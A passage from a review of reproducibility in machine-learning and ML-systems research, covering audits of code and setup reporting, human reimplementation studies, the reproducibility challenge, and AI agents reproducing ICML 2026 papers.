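- For twelve, they took the lengths or arrival times of requests from a real language-model service and assigned the adapters themselves.

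(The groups overlap, and 14 systems had no request workload at all.)

Even private data can cover too few adapters. The researchers who ran the experiment with mixed ranks later built LoRAServe, a system to deal with such slowdowns. The production trace they tested it on contained only five adapters, so they relabelled its requests as if they were for 50 to 200. The closest public dataset that Kliukovkin found comes from an image-generation service, and it records how many adapters each request used but not which ones.

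The little evidence from real services suggests that adapter popularity is very uneven. LoRAServe describes a region where a single model had over a thousand adapters and five of them drew more than 70% of the requests, which is far more concentrated than LoRazor's skewed test. Kliukovkin counted downloads of 7,051 public adapters from Hugging Face over 30 days and found that 1% of them accounted for 30% of the total. Downloads are a poor substitute for requests, though, since someone can download an adapter once and use it many times.

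The number of adapters in an experiment can also decide its result. Kliukovkin could find this number for 47 systems. The median main experiment used 20 adapters, and only four used 1,000 or more. Developers often reached the large numbers in their papers in a separate test that used random weights or copies of a few trained adapters. This is usually harmless in a test of speed alone, because multiplication takes as long with random numbers as with trained ones. It can be misleading for a system that compresses adapters or skips part of their computation, because the effect on the system's answers depends on what the adapters contain.

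### What a score for the setup would miss

Under the scheme that Rosendo and colleagues used, the dLoRA paper would earn full marks for describing its setup. One section gives the model sizes, the type and number of GPUs, the processors, the memory and the network. The paper also explains how the vLLM baseline worked, but a reader of the abstract alone cannot tell that "vLLM" meant separate copies of the model.

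Many of the papers probably share this problem. Kliukovkin could sort the vLLM baselines into five kinds, so most of the papers must say roughly how vLLM was configured. That information is lost when a headline or a later paper repeats only the speed-up.

Missing versions are a different problem, because even a careful reader cannot recover them. In 28 of the 39 papers, Kliukovkin found neither a version nor a code revision for any baseline. Such a paper can still pass a general test of whether it describes the setup, but a reader repeating the comparison must guess which version of vLLM to install, and that guess could decide whether the new system outperforms the baseline.

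A better score would separately rate each of the few details that the result depends on. For these systems, Kliukovkin's findings suggest that those details are the baseline's version and configuration, the number of distinct trained adapters, and the share of requests that each adapter receives. Edge-to-cloud papers would need to be scored on network conditions instead, so a single checklist for all systems research would either leave out something important or become very long.

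Kliukovkin did not measure any of the systems, so the study shows only that the published comparisons mix the five kinds of baseline, not how much those baselines differ on the same workload. The speed-ups from the three papers suggest that the differences can be large, but those tests also used different models and hardware.

### Comparing the code figures with the 2022 review

Kliukovkin could inspect code or an artifact record for 39% of the systems and found nothing for 55%. In the 2022 review, 32% of the papers shared at least some artifacts, and nothing was found for the other 68%. The rate of sharing in Kliukovkin's audit is 13 percentage points higher if we count the four systems with unopened archives or only a branch or draft change as sharing, and 7 points higher if we don't.

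The two studies also counted different things. Rosendo and colleagues counted datasets and configuration files as well as code, and separated complete from partial sharing. Kliukovkin looked for code or an artifact record, and searched elsewhere if the paper had no link. The audit did not grade completeness, so it has no figure comparable to the 8% of papers that shared everything in the first study. A paper that released its dataset but not its software might count as partial sharing in the first study and as no sharing in the second.

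The papers also differ. The review covered edge devices as well as cloud servers, while Kliukovkin's systems mostly run on data-centre GPUs and often start from open-source engines. More than a third of the audit's papers are preprints or workshop papers, some only weeks old, and code for them may still appear. This could partly explain why Kliukovkin found code for most of the ten systems dated 2024 but only about a third of the 31 dated 2026.

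Chance alone could also account for the difference. The review's 32% comes from 38 papers, so its Wilson interval runs from about 19% to 47%, which includes the audit's figure. Measuring a trend would require applying one definition to papers from the same field in different years, and checking each paper the same length of time after publication.

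## Large counts of code, data and setup reporting

One team has applied the same definitions to eleven years of papers on artificial intelligence (AI). A failed attempt to check one paper led to the earliest large count, which covered computer systems rather than AI.

### 601 computer systems papers

In 2012, Collberg and Proebsting of the University of Arizona read a computer security paper and thought they could defeat its analysis. They asked the researchers for the prototype and got no reply. They tried to rebuild it, but the paper contained an undefined variable and an invalid formula. They then made a public-records request for the researchers' emails, but declined to pay the $2,263.66 that the researchers' university asked for. Afterwards they measured how often outsiders meet such obstacles and published the results in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (2016).

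They began with 601 papers from eight ACM conferences and five journals, published between 2011 and 2013. They excluded papers whose results did not depend on code, papers that needed unusual hardware, and some papers by people they had already emailed, which left 402. Student assistants looked for the code in each article, then on the web, and finally wrote to the authors. They recorded code as unavailable if it was incomplete, if the authors required a signed agreement, or if it took more than two months to arrive.

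The assistants then tried to build each system, which means turning its source code into a working program. One assistant had 30 minutes, and if they failed, another tried with no time limit. Collberg and Proebsting called a paper "weakly repeatable" if they could get its code and build it, but they did not check the papers' results.

By this definition, 32.3% of the papers passed within 30 minutes and 48.3% with unlimited time. Including systems that the assistants could not build but that their authors said would build with reasonable effort raises the figure to 54.0%. At least 54% of the papers therefore had code that an outsider could get. The 48.3% is a share of all 402 papers, including those whose code nobody could get, though later papers sometimes quote it as the share of released code that works.

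A failed build is weak evidence that the code is broken, because whether a system builds also depends on who tries to build it. On Brown University's site *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"*, volunteers rechecked 36 systems that the Arizona team had recorded as not building, and got 34 of them to build. The site lists 115 systems as building, fewer than the roughly 130 that the published article counts as building within 30 minutes, so the volunteers probably worked from an earlier release of the data. The 36 systems may also not be representative, because the volunteers chose which ones to recheck and people are more likely to dispute a verdict they think is wrong.

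Code that builds successfully may not be the version used for the paper. Collberg and Proebsting asked authors about this, and 177 answered. Of these, 83.1% said the published code matched the version they had used, apart from minor fixes, 12.4% said they could still supply the right version, and 4.5% said they could not.

### 400 AI papers

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, scored what AI papers told their readers. They took 100 papers from each of four conferences, the 2013 and 2016 meetings of IJCAI and the 2014 and 2016 meetings of AAAI, both of which cover AI in general. Of the 400 papers, 325 reported experiments. For each they recorded 16 yes-or-no items in three groups: five on the method, four on the data and seven on the experiment. A paper's score for an exact rerun was the average share of items present in each group:

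score = (method + data + experiment) ÷ 3

The mean score was 0.24. Gundersen and Kjensmo also scored how well each paper supported a new implementation. The mean was 0.25 for a new implementation on the same data, which left out the experiment group, and 0.26 for one on different data, which used only the method group. No paper had every item in the method group, so none was complete by any of the three standards.

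That zero partly reflects strict scoring. To save time and avoid subjective judgements, Gundersen and Kjensmo gave credit for several items only if a paper named them explicitly. By this standard, only 20 of the 400 papers stated a research question and 5 named a research method, but a paper can be easy to rerun without these labels.

Gundersen and Kjensmo found that 223 (69%) of 325 experimental papers described their setup, but only 29 linked to the code for their method and 12 shared their results. Rosendo and colleagues found much the same pattern in edge-to-cloud papers. Gundersen and Kjensmo concluded that most published AI results were irreproducible, but they did not try to reproduce any, so their scores show only that the papers left out a great deal.

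### 56,800 papers read by a language model

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, extended the count to main-programme papers from 2014 to 2024 at AAAI, IJCAI and the three largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Of the 56,800 papers, 52,328 reported experiments. Gundersen was also part of this team.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, received the text of each paper with a description of each item and examples of what did and did not count. It output yes or no for each item and quoted the passage that supported its answer. The input included captions and the text of tables, but not figures, repositories or supplements.

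The team developed its instructions for the model on the 400 papers that Gundersen and Kjensmo had scored by hand, and dropped items that the model could not score reliably. It also dropped any item found in fewer than 25 of those papers, because that was too few to test whether the model could detect it. Shared results was dropped for this reason, with 12 papers, so the largest study of reproducibility reporting has no figure for how many papers share raw results.

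Seven items remained, and the team tested the model on them with 160 new papers, chosen at random and labelled by hand. The usual measure for such a test is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The published precision, recall and accuracy figures also determine how many of the 160 papers people and the model credited with each item.

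| Item | Papers, by hand | Papers, by model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to code | 74 | 81 | 92.9% |
| Public dataset | 119 | 124 | 96.3% |
| How the data was split for training and testing | 55 | 53 | 81.5% |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm) | 70 | 79 | 94.0% |
| Hardware | 55 | 57 | 96.4% |
| Software with version numbers | 14 | 18 | 81.3% |
| Experimental setup | 101 | 131 | 86.2% |

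The model counted slightly more papers than people did as sharing code, and 30 more as adequately describing their setup. In five runs over the original 400 papers, it gave the same answer about setup every time for only 74% of them, compared with over 95% for code. Judging whether a description is adequate is more subjective than checking for a link. For systems research, the most worrying result is that people found software versions in only 14 of the 160 papers.

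Reporting improved from 2014 to 2024. The share of experimental papers with a link to code rose from 13% to 69%, far more than the model's errors could explain. The share that used public data rose from 68% to 91%, the share with both rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The share with at least five of the seven items rose from 8% to 43%, but only 1.7% of papers had all seven in 2024.

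The code figures count links without checking whether they still work. Gundersen and Kjensmo had checked this, but Coakley and colleagues dropped the requirement because the model couldn't follow links. A paper therefore scores the same whether its link leads to a complete system, a few scripts or a deleted page. The public data criterion is even easier to meet, because using a well-known dataset is enough, even if the paper's authors have released nothing.

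### From sharing to an estimated reproducibility rate

Coakley and colleagues also estimated how much of this research others could reproduce. They multiplied the share of papers in each sharing class by a success rate from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, in which a team tried to reproduce 30 published studies. The rates were 86% for papers with code and public data, and 33% for papers with public data only:

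2014: 0.11 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.33 = 0.28

2024: 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64

The estimated rate rose from 28% to 64%. This estimate in effect counts papers with private data as failures, because the team had no success rate for them but kept them in the total. Without those papers, the estimated rate rose from about 42% to 70%. Some of the reported improvement therefore comes from the shift towards public data rather than from a higher success rate among papers that already used it.

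The success rates are a bigger problem because they come from so few papers. The 86% is 6 papers out of 7, and the 33% is 5 out of 15. If one more of the seven attempts had failed, the estimate for 2024 would be 55%. The Wilson intervals run from 49% to 97% for the first rate and from 15% to 58% for the second. With both rates at the bottom of their intervals, the 2024 estimate is 35%, and with both at the top it is 78%, though both are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

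The direction of the trend is safer than its size. The same two rates apply to both years, so the change between them is

0.53 × (rate with code) − 0.30 × (rate without code)

With the published rates, the estimate rises by about 36 points. It still rises by about 8 points even if the first rate is as low as 49% and the second as high as 58%.

This calculation assumes that the rates stayed the same for a decade. The 30 studies date from 2012 to 2016, when few researchers released code, and those who did were probably more careful than average. Now that most papers link to code, the average release may be worse, or it may be better because tools for packaging software have improved. The 30 studies were also well cited, and the researchers who tried to reproduce them say this could make the rates too high. Coakley and colleagues call their estimate "highly uncertain" and say they found no better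 data to base it on.

### The NeurIPS checklist

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) describes the reproducibility programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The programme had a code submission policy, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers, and a checklist that authors had to complete at submission. According to Coakley and colleagues, the checklist covered six of their seven items, all except pseudocode. AAAI and IJCAI introduced checklists in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR introduced an optional reproducibility statement in 2022.

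The programme seemed to succeed immediately. Meta AI's *new code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* reports that about 75% of final NeurIPS 2019 papers included code, up from 50% a year earlier.

Coakley and colleagues were more sceptical. For each item at each conference, they fitted one straight line to the years before the checklist and another to the years after. The slope was steeper afterwards in 15 of the 35 cases, about what chance would produce. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with code grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before 2019 and by 4.9 a year afterwards. Across all five conferences, it was already rising by 4.2 points a year between 2014 and 2018. They conclude that researchers were moving towards openness anyway, and that the checklists may also have resulted from that movement.

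There is strong evidence that improvement began before the checklists, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. Comparing slopes can miss a sudden jump. If code sharing rose from 50% to 75% in one year and then resumed its old pace, the slopes before and after would be nearly equal. The slopes for ICML after its checklist are also based on only two years, and public datasets were already so common that their growth had to slow. Coakley and colleagues have released their answers for every paper, so anyone could test for a jump in 2019.

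Hardware reporting is the exception. Its slope became steeper at all five conferences, rising at NeurIPS from 0.8 to 11.7 points a year. A checklist probably works best for this kind of item, because naming the GPU takes one sentence and reveals nothing sensitive, and authors may have left it out only because nobody asked. Authors can still answer a checklist carelessly, which audits test by comparing the answers with the code.

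### Counts that include the repositories

In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 on using language models to write, test and repair software. They opened the papers' repositories by hand and recorded seven kinds of problem, which they call "reproducibility smells".

| Problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|
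| Restricted access or unclear licence | 35.9% |
| Code missing, incomplete or impossible to run | 35.5% |
| Versions not stated | 32.2% |
| Software environment or hardware not specified | 21.1% |
| Model, prompts or model settings missing | 9.2% |
| Data missing or poorly described | 8.0% |
| Poor documentation | 3.6% |
| None of these | 13.3% |

Nearly two thirds of the papers had no problems with their code, which is close to the 69% that Coakley and colleagues found with a link. But only 13.3% had no problems of any kind. For some of the others, the problems were largely unavoidable, because a study of a commercial model depends on a company's terms of access.

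Siddiq and colleagues found that the share of papers with code problems fell from 44% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, but they changed their sample over this period. The later papers come mostly from three leading conferences, while the earlier ones include preprints and papers from many venues, so the fall may reflect stricter referees. Problems with versions rose despite the stricter venues, from none of the 7 papers in 2020 to 41% of the 169 in 2025. Kliukovkin also found problems with versions in an audit of adapter servers.

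In *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues (2026) scored 168 papers from one track of the field's main conference between 2016 and 2025, and also spent up to two hours trying to run each paper's code. Evolutionary computation searches for good solutions to a problem by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates, and its results depend on random choices.

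Only 62 papers (36.9%) supplied anything beyond the paper itself, and for 12 of them this was just an extra PDF. Another 11 papers had links that no longer worked. Only three papers provided enough material to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the authors. The average paper reported 62% of the checklist items that applied to it, with no significant change over the ten years, unlike at the large AI conferences.

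The team also built RECAP, a program that uses a small language model to fill in the same checklist. It reads the paper, downloads the linked repository and tries to run the code for up to five minutes. It failed on 13 of the 168 papers because their repositories were too large for the model. On the rest, it matched the human answers on an average of 76.8% of the checklist items per paper.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Da Ros and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

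κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

RECAP's kappa was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The actual rate of disagreement was closer to 23% of the answers, but Da Ros and colleagues misread the kappa as disagreement on about a third. Much of the disagreement was over whether an item was missing or did not apply, and merging those two answers raised kappa to 0.75.

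The same formula applied to the 160 test papers of Coakley and colleagues gives a kappa of about 0.86 for links to code but only 0.52 for the experimental setup. Automated scoring is therefore good enough to track code sharing across thousands of papers, but not to judge whether an experiment is well described. People also disagree about such descriptions, and a low kappa may partly reflect a vague question.

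### Why systems papers share less

Code and other artifacts appear to be much less available in research on machine-learning systems than in AI research in general. In 2024, 69% of papers at the five AI conferences linked to code, but only 32% of the edge-to-cloud papers shared any artifacts, and Kliukovkin could inspect code for only 39% of the adapter servers.

Part of this gap comes from comparing different years. The edge-to-cloud papers date from 2017 to 2021. According to the trend lines of Coakley and colleagues, roughly 30% of AI papers shared code in 2018 and 50% in 2021, so the edge-to-cloud papers were at most a little behind. The adapter servers are more recent and so are better evidence of a real lag, but Kliukovkin looked for code that could be inspected, which is a stricter test than looking for a link in the text.

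Some fields of AI share much less than the average. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) found that only 26% of papers on AI for healthcare used public data and shared their code, compared with 64% at the five conferences. In radiomics, which extracts measurements from medical scans, Semmelrock and colleagues cite a review in which 16 of 257 papers shared their data or used public datasets. Patient privacy explains much of the low sharing in these medical fields.

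Systems researchers have a similar difficulty with workloads. Someone who trains an image classifier can pass the data test by using a public dataset, but there is no equivalent public record of requests for someone who builds an adapter server.

Company involvement is a less convincing explanation for gaps in sharing and reporting than it was. In Collberg and Proebsting's sample, papers written entirely in industry had a low rate of repeatability, and joint papers were also below average. Coakley and colleagues compared papers with and without a company author on every item, conference and year. Company papers did better in 200 of 377 comparisons, which is no clear difference. They suggest that companies may now publish mainly work they are willing to release. If so, the published record would look open but leave out the most valuable systems.

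The replies that Collberg and Proebsting received suggest that the software itself was hard to share, in ways that a training script for a standard model rarely is. One group had built its technique on top of a commercial tool that it could not share. Another had written a scheduler for an operating system that no longer existed. A third had stopped sharing altogether, because its system grew more complex with every doctoral student and helping outsiders took more time than the group's own research. Collberg and Proebsting therefore proposed that research funders pay for programmers to document and maintain code, and that every paper state at submission what its authors will share, for how long and with how much support.

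## Attempts by people to reproduce published results

Checking whether a published result is right requires trying to reproduce it, not just counting links to code. This is slow, so the studies that do it cover far fewer papers. The two best-known reproduction studies of AI papers differ on whether the person reproducing a result should use the original code.

### 255 papers rebuilt from scratch

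*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) analyses 255 papers that Raff had tried to implement. The papers date from 1984 to 2017, and each proposed a new algorithm. He made most of the attempts for JSAT, a machine-learning library he wrote. He wrote all the code for each method himself, though he used standard libraries and sometimes emailed the authors with questions. He left out papers by friends and colleagues, and any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded in reproducing the work.

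He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper claimed a speed-up of several hundred times, the same order of magnitude was enough, so a measured speed-up of 300 times confirmed a claimed 700 times. If it claimed that a method outperformed others, at least 90% of the rankings had to agree. As a last resort, he accepted results within 10% of the published figures.

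By these rules he reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 63.5%, including some whose authors helped him. For 50 papers he emailed the authors, and he got answers for 26. He reproduced 22 of those 26, or about 85%, and one of the 24 whose authors did not answer. If all 22 successes depended on the answers, the rate from the papers alone would be 140 of 255, or 55%. The 85% applies only to the 26 papers, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* and *Let's Strengthen Verifiability* both describe the overall rate as rising to about that level when authors help.

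Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested whether each was related to successful reproduction. Ten were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a relationship less than 5% of the time. With 26 tests, chance should produce about one such result. The two weakest of the ten (more tables, and fewer equations per page) would not be significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

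| Feature | Papers reproduced | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed to write a full implementation | One: 45 of 45. Two or three: 70 of 78 (90%). Four or five: 33 of 57 (58%). Six or more: 14 of 75 (19%) | Yes |
| Hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) | Stated: 138 of 192 (72%). Missing or partly stated: 24 of 63 (38%) | Yes |
| Authors' response to questions | Answered: 22 of 26 (85%). No answer: 1 of 24 (4%) | Yes |
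| Length of the code | Up to 500 lines: 82 of 103 (80%). Up to 1,500: 50 of 88 (57%). Longer: 30 of 64 (47%) | Yes |
| Authors' code public | Yes: 92 of 136 (68%). No: 70 of 119 (59%) | No |
| Computer named in the paper | Yes: 41 of 58 (71%). No: 121 of 197 (61%) | No |

Readability has the strongest relationship with reproducibility, but that relationship is also the hardest to interpret. Raff scored readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he had implemented the whole algorithm. People reread a paper when they are stuck, so difficulty in reproducing a paper may have lowered its readability score, just as poor readability may have made it harder to reproduce. The result for hyperparameters is easier to trust, because Raff could check whether a paper included them without knowing how the attempt had gone.

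Pseudocode is one of the seven items that Coakley and colleagues counted in 56,800 papers, but Raff found that it helps only if it is detailed. He reproduced 82% of the papers whose pseudocode was close to real code, 73% of those with no pseudocode, and 40% of those with a terse list of steps that referred to other parts of the paper.

The year of publication, the conference or journal, the presence of an appendix and the use of a simplified example made no difference. The result for public code has received the most attention. Papers with public code were reproduced 9 percentage points more often. This difference could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with anything from a 3-point disadvantage to a 21-point advantage. Raff never used the code, so his result shows only that authors who released it did not write clearly better or worse descriptions, not whether code helps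 the people who run it.

### Whether 63.5% is too high or too low

In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, Raff calls his success rate (62% in that article) a lower bound because specialists might succeed where he failed. For example, he could not reproduce any of the six Bayesian papers or the four fairness papers, but he does not think those fields are irreproducible.

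*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* argues that Raff's figure is probably too high, because he chose papers that suited his library and each one he implemented may have made the next one easier. His data give little support to the second point, since his success rate did not change significantly with the year in which he first tried a paper. But many of the early papers described well-known methods, which he could also learn from lecture notes, and this may have hidden an improvement.

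Raff's rule for excluding papers probably raised the rate too. If he got stuck and read the authors' code, he excluded the paper instead of counting it as a failure. The 63.5% is best read as the success rate of one skilled and very persistent person on papers that interested him. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, with breaks.

### Thirty highly cited AI studies

Gundersen's team chose the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, as ranked in January 2018. It then dropped eight of the 30 because they required new data or special hardware. One of the eight was the paper on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program.

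Seven of the remaining 22 papers had public code and data, and 15 had only public data. The team ran the public code, writing any missing parts, and wrote its own code for the other papers. It spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact the authors, because it thought the published documentation should be enough.

The team defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset. It counted a paper as a success if every experiment it completed reproduced the original numbers or supported the original conclusion, and as a partial success if only some did.

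| Outcome | Code and data public (7 papers) | Only data public (15 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | 1 |
| Partial success | 1 | 4 |
| Every completed experiment failed | 1 | 5 |
| No experiment completed | 0 | 5 |
| Success or partial success | 6 (86%) | 5 (33%) |

The team counted some papers as successes after checking only part of them. It ran out of time on 12 of the 22 papers and finished every experiment for only three. One of the successes was a paper on image quality for which the team completed one of ten experiments.

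With so few papers, the gap between 86% and 33% is only moderately strong evidence that sharing code makes a difference. If it made none, a gap at least that large would still appear about 6% of the time. The evidence is much stronger for full successes, where a gap as large as five out of seven against one out of 15 would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

A larger problem is that the two rates come from different tasks. The team mostly reran papers with code and reimplemented papers without it. Rerunning is easier, so the gap would probably appear even if the results in both groups were equally sound. *RECLAIM* reports a similar gap for AI agents, whose best rate fell from 41% to 15% when they had to rebuild the method.

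Other people who have worked with public code have succeeded less often. Gundersen's team cites an attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers from their code and data that had a success rate of 25%. For *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), researchers considered 24 papers for students to reproduce and got accurate results from only three. With the others, the models took too long to train, the code did not run on the researchers' computers, the documentation was incomplete or the results differed. The 86% that Coakley and colleagues used in their estimate for the whole field is therefore at the high end.

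### Documentation of code and of data

Gundersen's team also recorded 20 types of problems in the 22 papers. It concluded that poorly documented data is associated with failure to reproduce results, but that poorly documented code does not matter as long as the code is public.

The evidence that problems with data make papers harder to reproduce is suggestive. In five papers, the dataset that the team found online did not match the one described, and four papers did not explain how the data was divided for training and testing. The team failed to reproduce any paper with either problem, but it failed to reproduce most papers without public code anyway. If all five papers with mismatched data lacked public code, there would be about a one in twelve chance of all five failing even if the mismatch had no effect.

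The finding on code is weaker because the sample could hardly have shown anything else. Only papers that released code can have missing scripts or unclear versions, and the team reproduced six of those seven to some extent, so nearly every flaw in the code belonged to a paper that counted as reproduced. For example, the team reproduced all four papers that did not specify their random seeds, but this does not show that leaving out the seed helps. To measure the effect of code documentation, the team would have needed many more papers with public code, including a fair number that it could not reproduce.

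Gundersen's team also found no relationship between unstated hyperparameters and failure to reproduce a result, which appears to contradict Raff. But only six of the papers it studied left hyperparameters unstated, and someone who has the original code can often read the hyperparameters from it, which Raff could not do.

### The dispute over using the authors' code

Raff argues that a paper should contain what its authors learned, so if others need the code to get the result, the paper has left out something important. He also worries that rerunning the code would repeat any bugs in it.

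Raff and Farris (2022) argue in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* that releasing code can do harm, because without it a method spreads only if other people manage to rebuild it, which pushes its authors to explain it properly. Their main example is word2vec, a 2013 method that represents words as lists of numbers. Researchers used and studied the released program for six years before anyone publicly documented that it did not perform the steps in the paper. They also worry that authors who release code will leave details out of their papers.

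They admit that their evidence is thin and call the article an opinion piece. The word2vec example also supports the opposite view, since people found the mismatch only because the code was public. Raff's own sample does not show that releasing code leads to careless writing, since he reproduced slightly more of the papers with released code.

The argument for using the original code is that a failed reimplementation is hard to interpret. Gundersen's team got no positive result for ten of the 15 papers without code, and it admits that its own programs may contain bugs. The description of the implementation was ambiguous in 12 of the 22 papers, and code settles such ambiguities. The team spent its 40 hours on one of the ten, a 2014 paper that extends word2vec to whole documents, without completing an experiment. Raff and Farris note that even one of that paper's authors could not reproduce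 it, so the team was probably not to blame, but its failed attempt alone could not have shown this.

Raff cannot reliably explain his 93 failures either, because he did not record the reasons. From memory, he blames unclear notation, missing steps, missing hyperparameters and equations given without their derivatives. He says he rarely suspected that a result was false. He succeeded more often when authors answered his questions, which suggests that many papers lacked details, although authors with a working method may also be more willing to reply.

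Each method therefore settles different claims:

| Claim | Running the authors' code | Rebuilding the method from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' code produces the published figures | Tests this directly, if the setup is the same | Does not test this |
| The paper explains the method well enough to rebuild it | Does not test this | Success shows that it does. Failure may be the rebuilder's fault |
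| The result does not come from a bug in the authors' code | Does not test this, though reading the code may reveal a bug | Success is good evidence, unless the new code has the same bug |
| The method is better than its baseline | Repeats the authors' comparison, including any unfair settings | Success is good evidence if the rebuilder also sets up the baseline independently |

Raff and Farris partly agree with Gundersen's team about shared code. They call open code valuable, and Gundersen's team warns that running code does not show that it implements the method in the paper. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), Raff, Benaroch and colleagues treat rerunning the original code as the step before reimplementing the method, because outsiders who cannot get a result with the original code are unlikely to get it with new code.

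A team with time both to rebuild a method and to use the original code may learn more by rebuilding it first. The team could record the outcome and open the original code only if the attempt fails. The first result would still be independent, and comparing the two programs would often show whether the mistake was in the paper, the original code or the team's work.

### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

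The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge collects volunteers' attempts to reproduce published results. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), Joelle Pineau started it at the ICLR conference in 2018, when participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. In 2026 it became an official track of NeurIPS. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, which their authors will present in Sydney on 10 December.

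NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) lets participants choose any paper published at a leading machine-learning conference or journal since 2025, rather than assigning papers or drawing a random sample. Participants first submit their report to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, whose reviewers judge the report's quality. The challenge's committee then checks mainly whether the report fits the track.

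The choice of papers is uneven as a result. According to *Let's Strengthen Verifiability*, participants chose only 173 of the 1,427 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019. Students do much of the work, and they probably prefer papers that they can test within a term and with few resources. According to *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (2021), nine of the 23 reports accepted in the 2020–2021 round came from one course at the University of Amsterdam. In 2026, two of the 16 accepted papers test the same study of bilinear networks, and two others test the same fairness method, FACTER. Such overlaps let readers compare two independent attempts, but they reduce the number of original papers covered.

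The choice of reports for publication may also distort the published record. Reviewers criticised some of the rejected Amsterdam reports for offering no new insights, so a confirmation may have been harder to publish than a surprising failure. The 2026 call explicitly states that confirmations are welcome.

The challenge's reports are therefore better evidence about individual papers than about how often the field's results can be reproduced. *CORE-Bench* (2024), a test of AI agents that rerun published code, counts 44 reports from the 2022 round, 28 of which tested papers with all their code and data public. Participants fully reproduced 18 of these papers (64%) and partly reproduced the other ten. Even for the 18 fully reproduced papers, many of the original programs contained errors or relied on outdated packages.

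### Few systems papers in the samples

These attempts hardly cover machine-learning systems. None of Raff's topic categories is for systems. The closest is parallel learning, where he reproduced two of five papers. None of the titles accepted for the 2026 challenge is about software for training or serving models, though the call does not exclude such work.

Two of the 30 highly cited studies are clearly systems papers. One introduced XGBoost, a widely used program that builds large collections of decision trees quickly. The team counted the paper as a success after completing two of its four experiments, but the published results do not show whether those two measured accuracy or speed. The other introduced MLlib, the machine-learning library for Spark, which spreads computation over many machines. The team dropped that paper and seven others.

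Raff's rules for counting a reproduction as successful also suit algorithms better than systems. For very large speed-ups, Raff required only a result of the same order of magnitude, because such speed-ups depend heavily on how well each program is written. By that rule, a rebuilt dLoRA that was 20 times as fast as its baseline would probably count as reproducing the reported speed-up of 57.9 times, although the difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding how many GPUs to buy.

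The most relevant evidence for systems research comes from Raff's attempts to reproduce ten papers that needed a cluster of computers. He had access to a cluster but reproduced none of them, compared with 66% of the other papers. Ten papers is a small sample, but the upper end of the Wilson interval for 0 out of 10 is only 28%. Raff suggests that the software for distributed computing may not have been mature enough, or that the papers left out details such as how the machines were connected and how the cluster scheduled its jobs. He did not have enough information to tell which explanation was right.

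## Attempts by AI agents to reproduce published results

Raff spent years trying to reproduce 255 papers. An AI agent, a language model that can read files, write code and run commands, can attempt one in hours, and in 2026 researchers began using agents to check large parts of a conference at once. The results are harder to interpret than Raff's because agents make mistakes that a skilled person would rarely make, they often run a much smaller experiment than the original, and another language model usually grades their work.

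### The steps of an agent's reproduction

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, invited people to reproduce the papers of that year's ICML conference with their own agents. Its instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, set out steps that most such projects share. For the invented server with twice the throughput of an existing engine, they would look like this:

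1. The agent reads the paper and lists its main claims, including the doubling of throughput at the same delay.
2. It looks for the code, data and trained weights. If the developers released none, it must still try to build its own version from the paper.
3. It installs the software and repairs whatever no longer works, such as a call to a library that has since changed.
4. It runs a tiny test to catch bugs, then a larger experiment on a rented GPU. Here that means sending the same requests to both engines at several loads.
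5. It compares its numbers with the paper's and decides whether any difference is small enough to ignore.
6. It publishes a log of the commands, hardware, scale and results, along with the files.

Under Hugging Face's rules, a program records each command with its script, output and duration, and the participant must publish the whole working folder. A logbook that follows these rules would score higher than almost every paper in the edge-to-cloud review.

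The rules are looser about the size of the experiment. Agents may run a "toy" version only if the real one is unavailable or infeasible, and must label it as such. But an agent that replaces the paper's model with a similar open one need not use the label, unless the model is the paper's own contribution. This exception is reasonable for many claims about accuracy but riskier for the invented server, because the model's size determines how much GPU memory is left for requests, and so how many the server can process together.

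### The ICML 2026 event

The event ran from 15 July to 2 August. Abid (2026) reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. The outcomes overlap because one paper can have both a verified and a falsified claim.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
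| At least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 (11%) |

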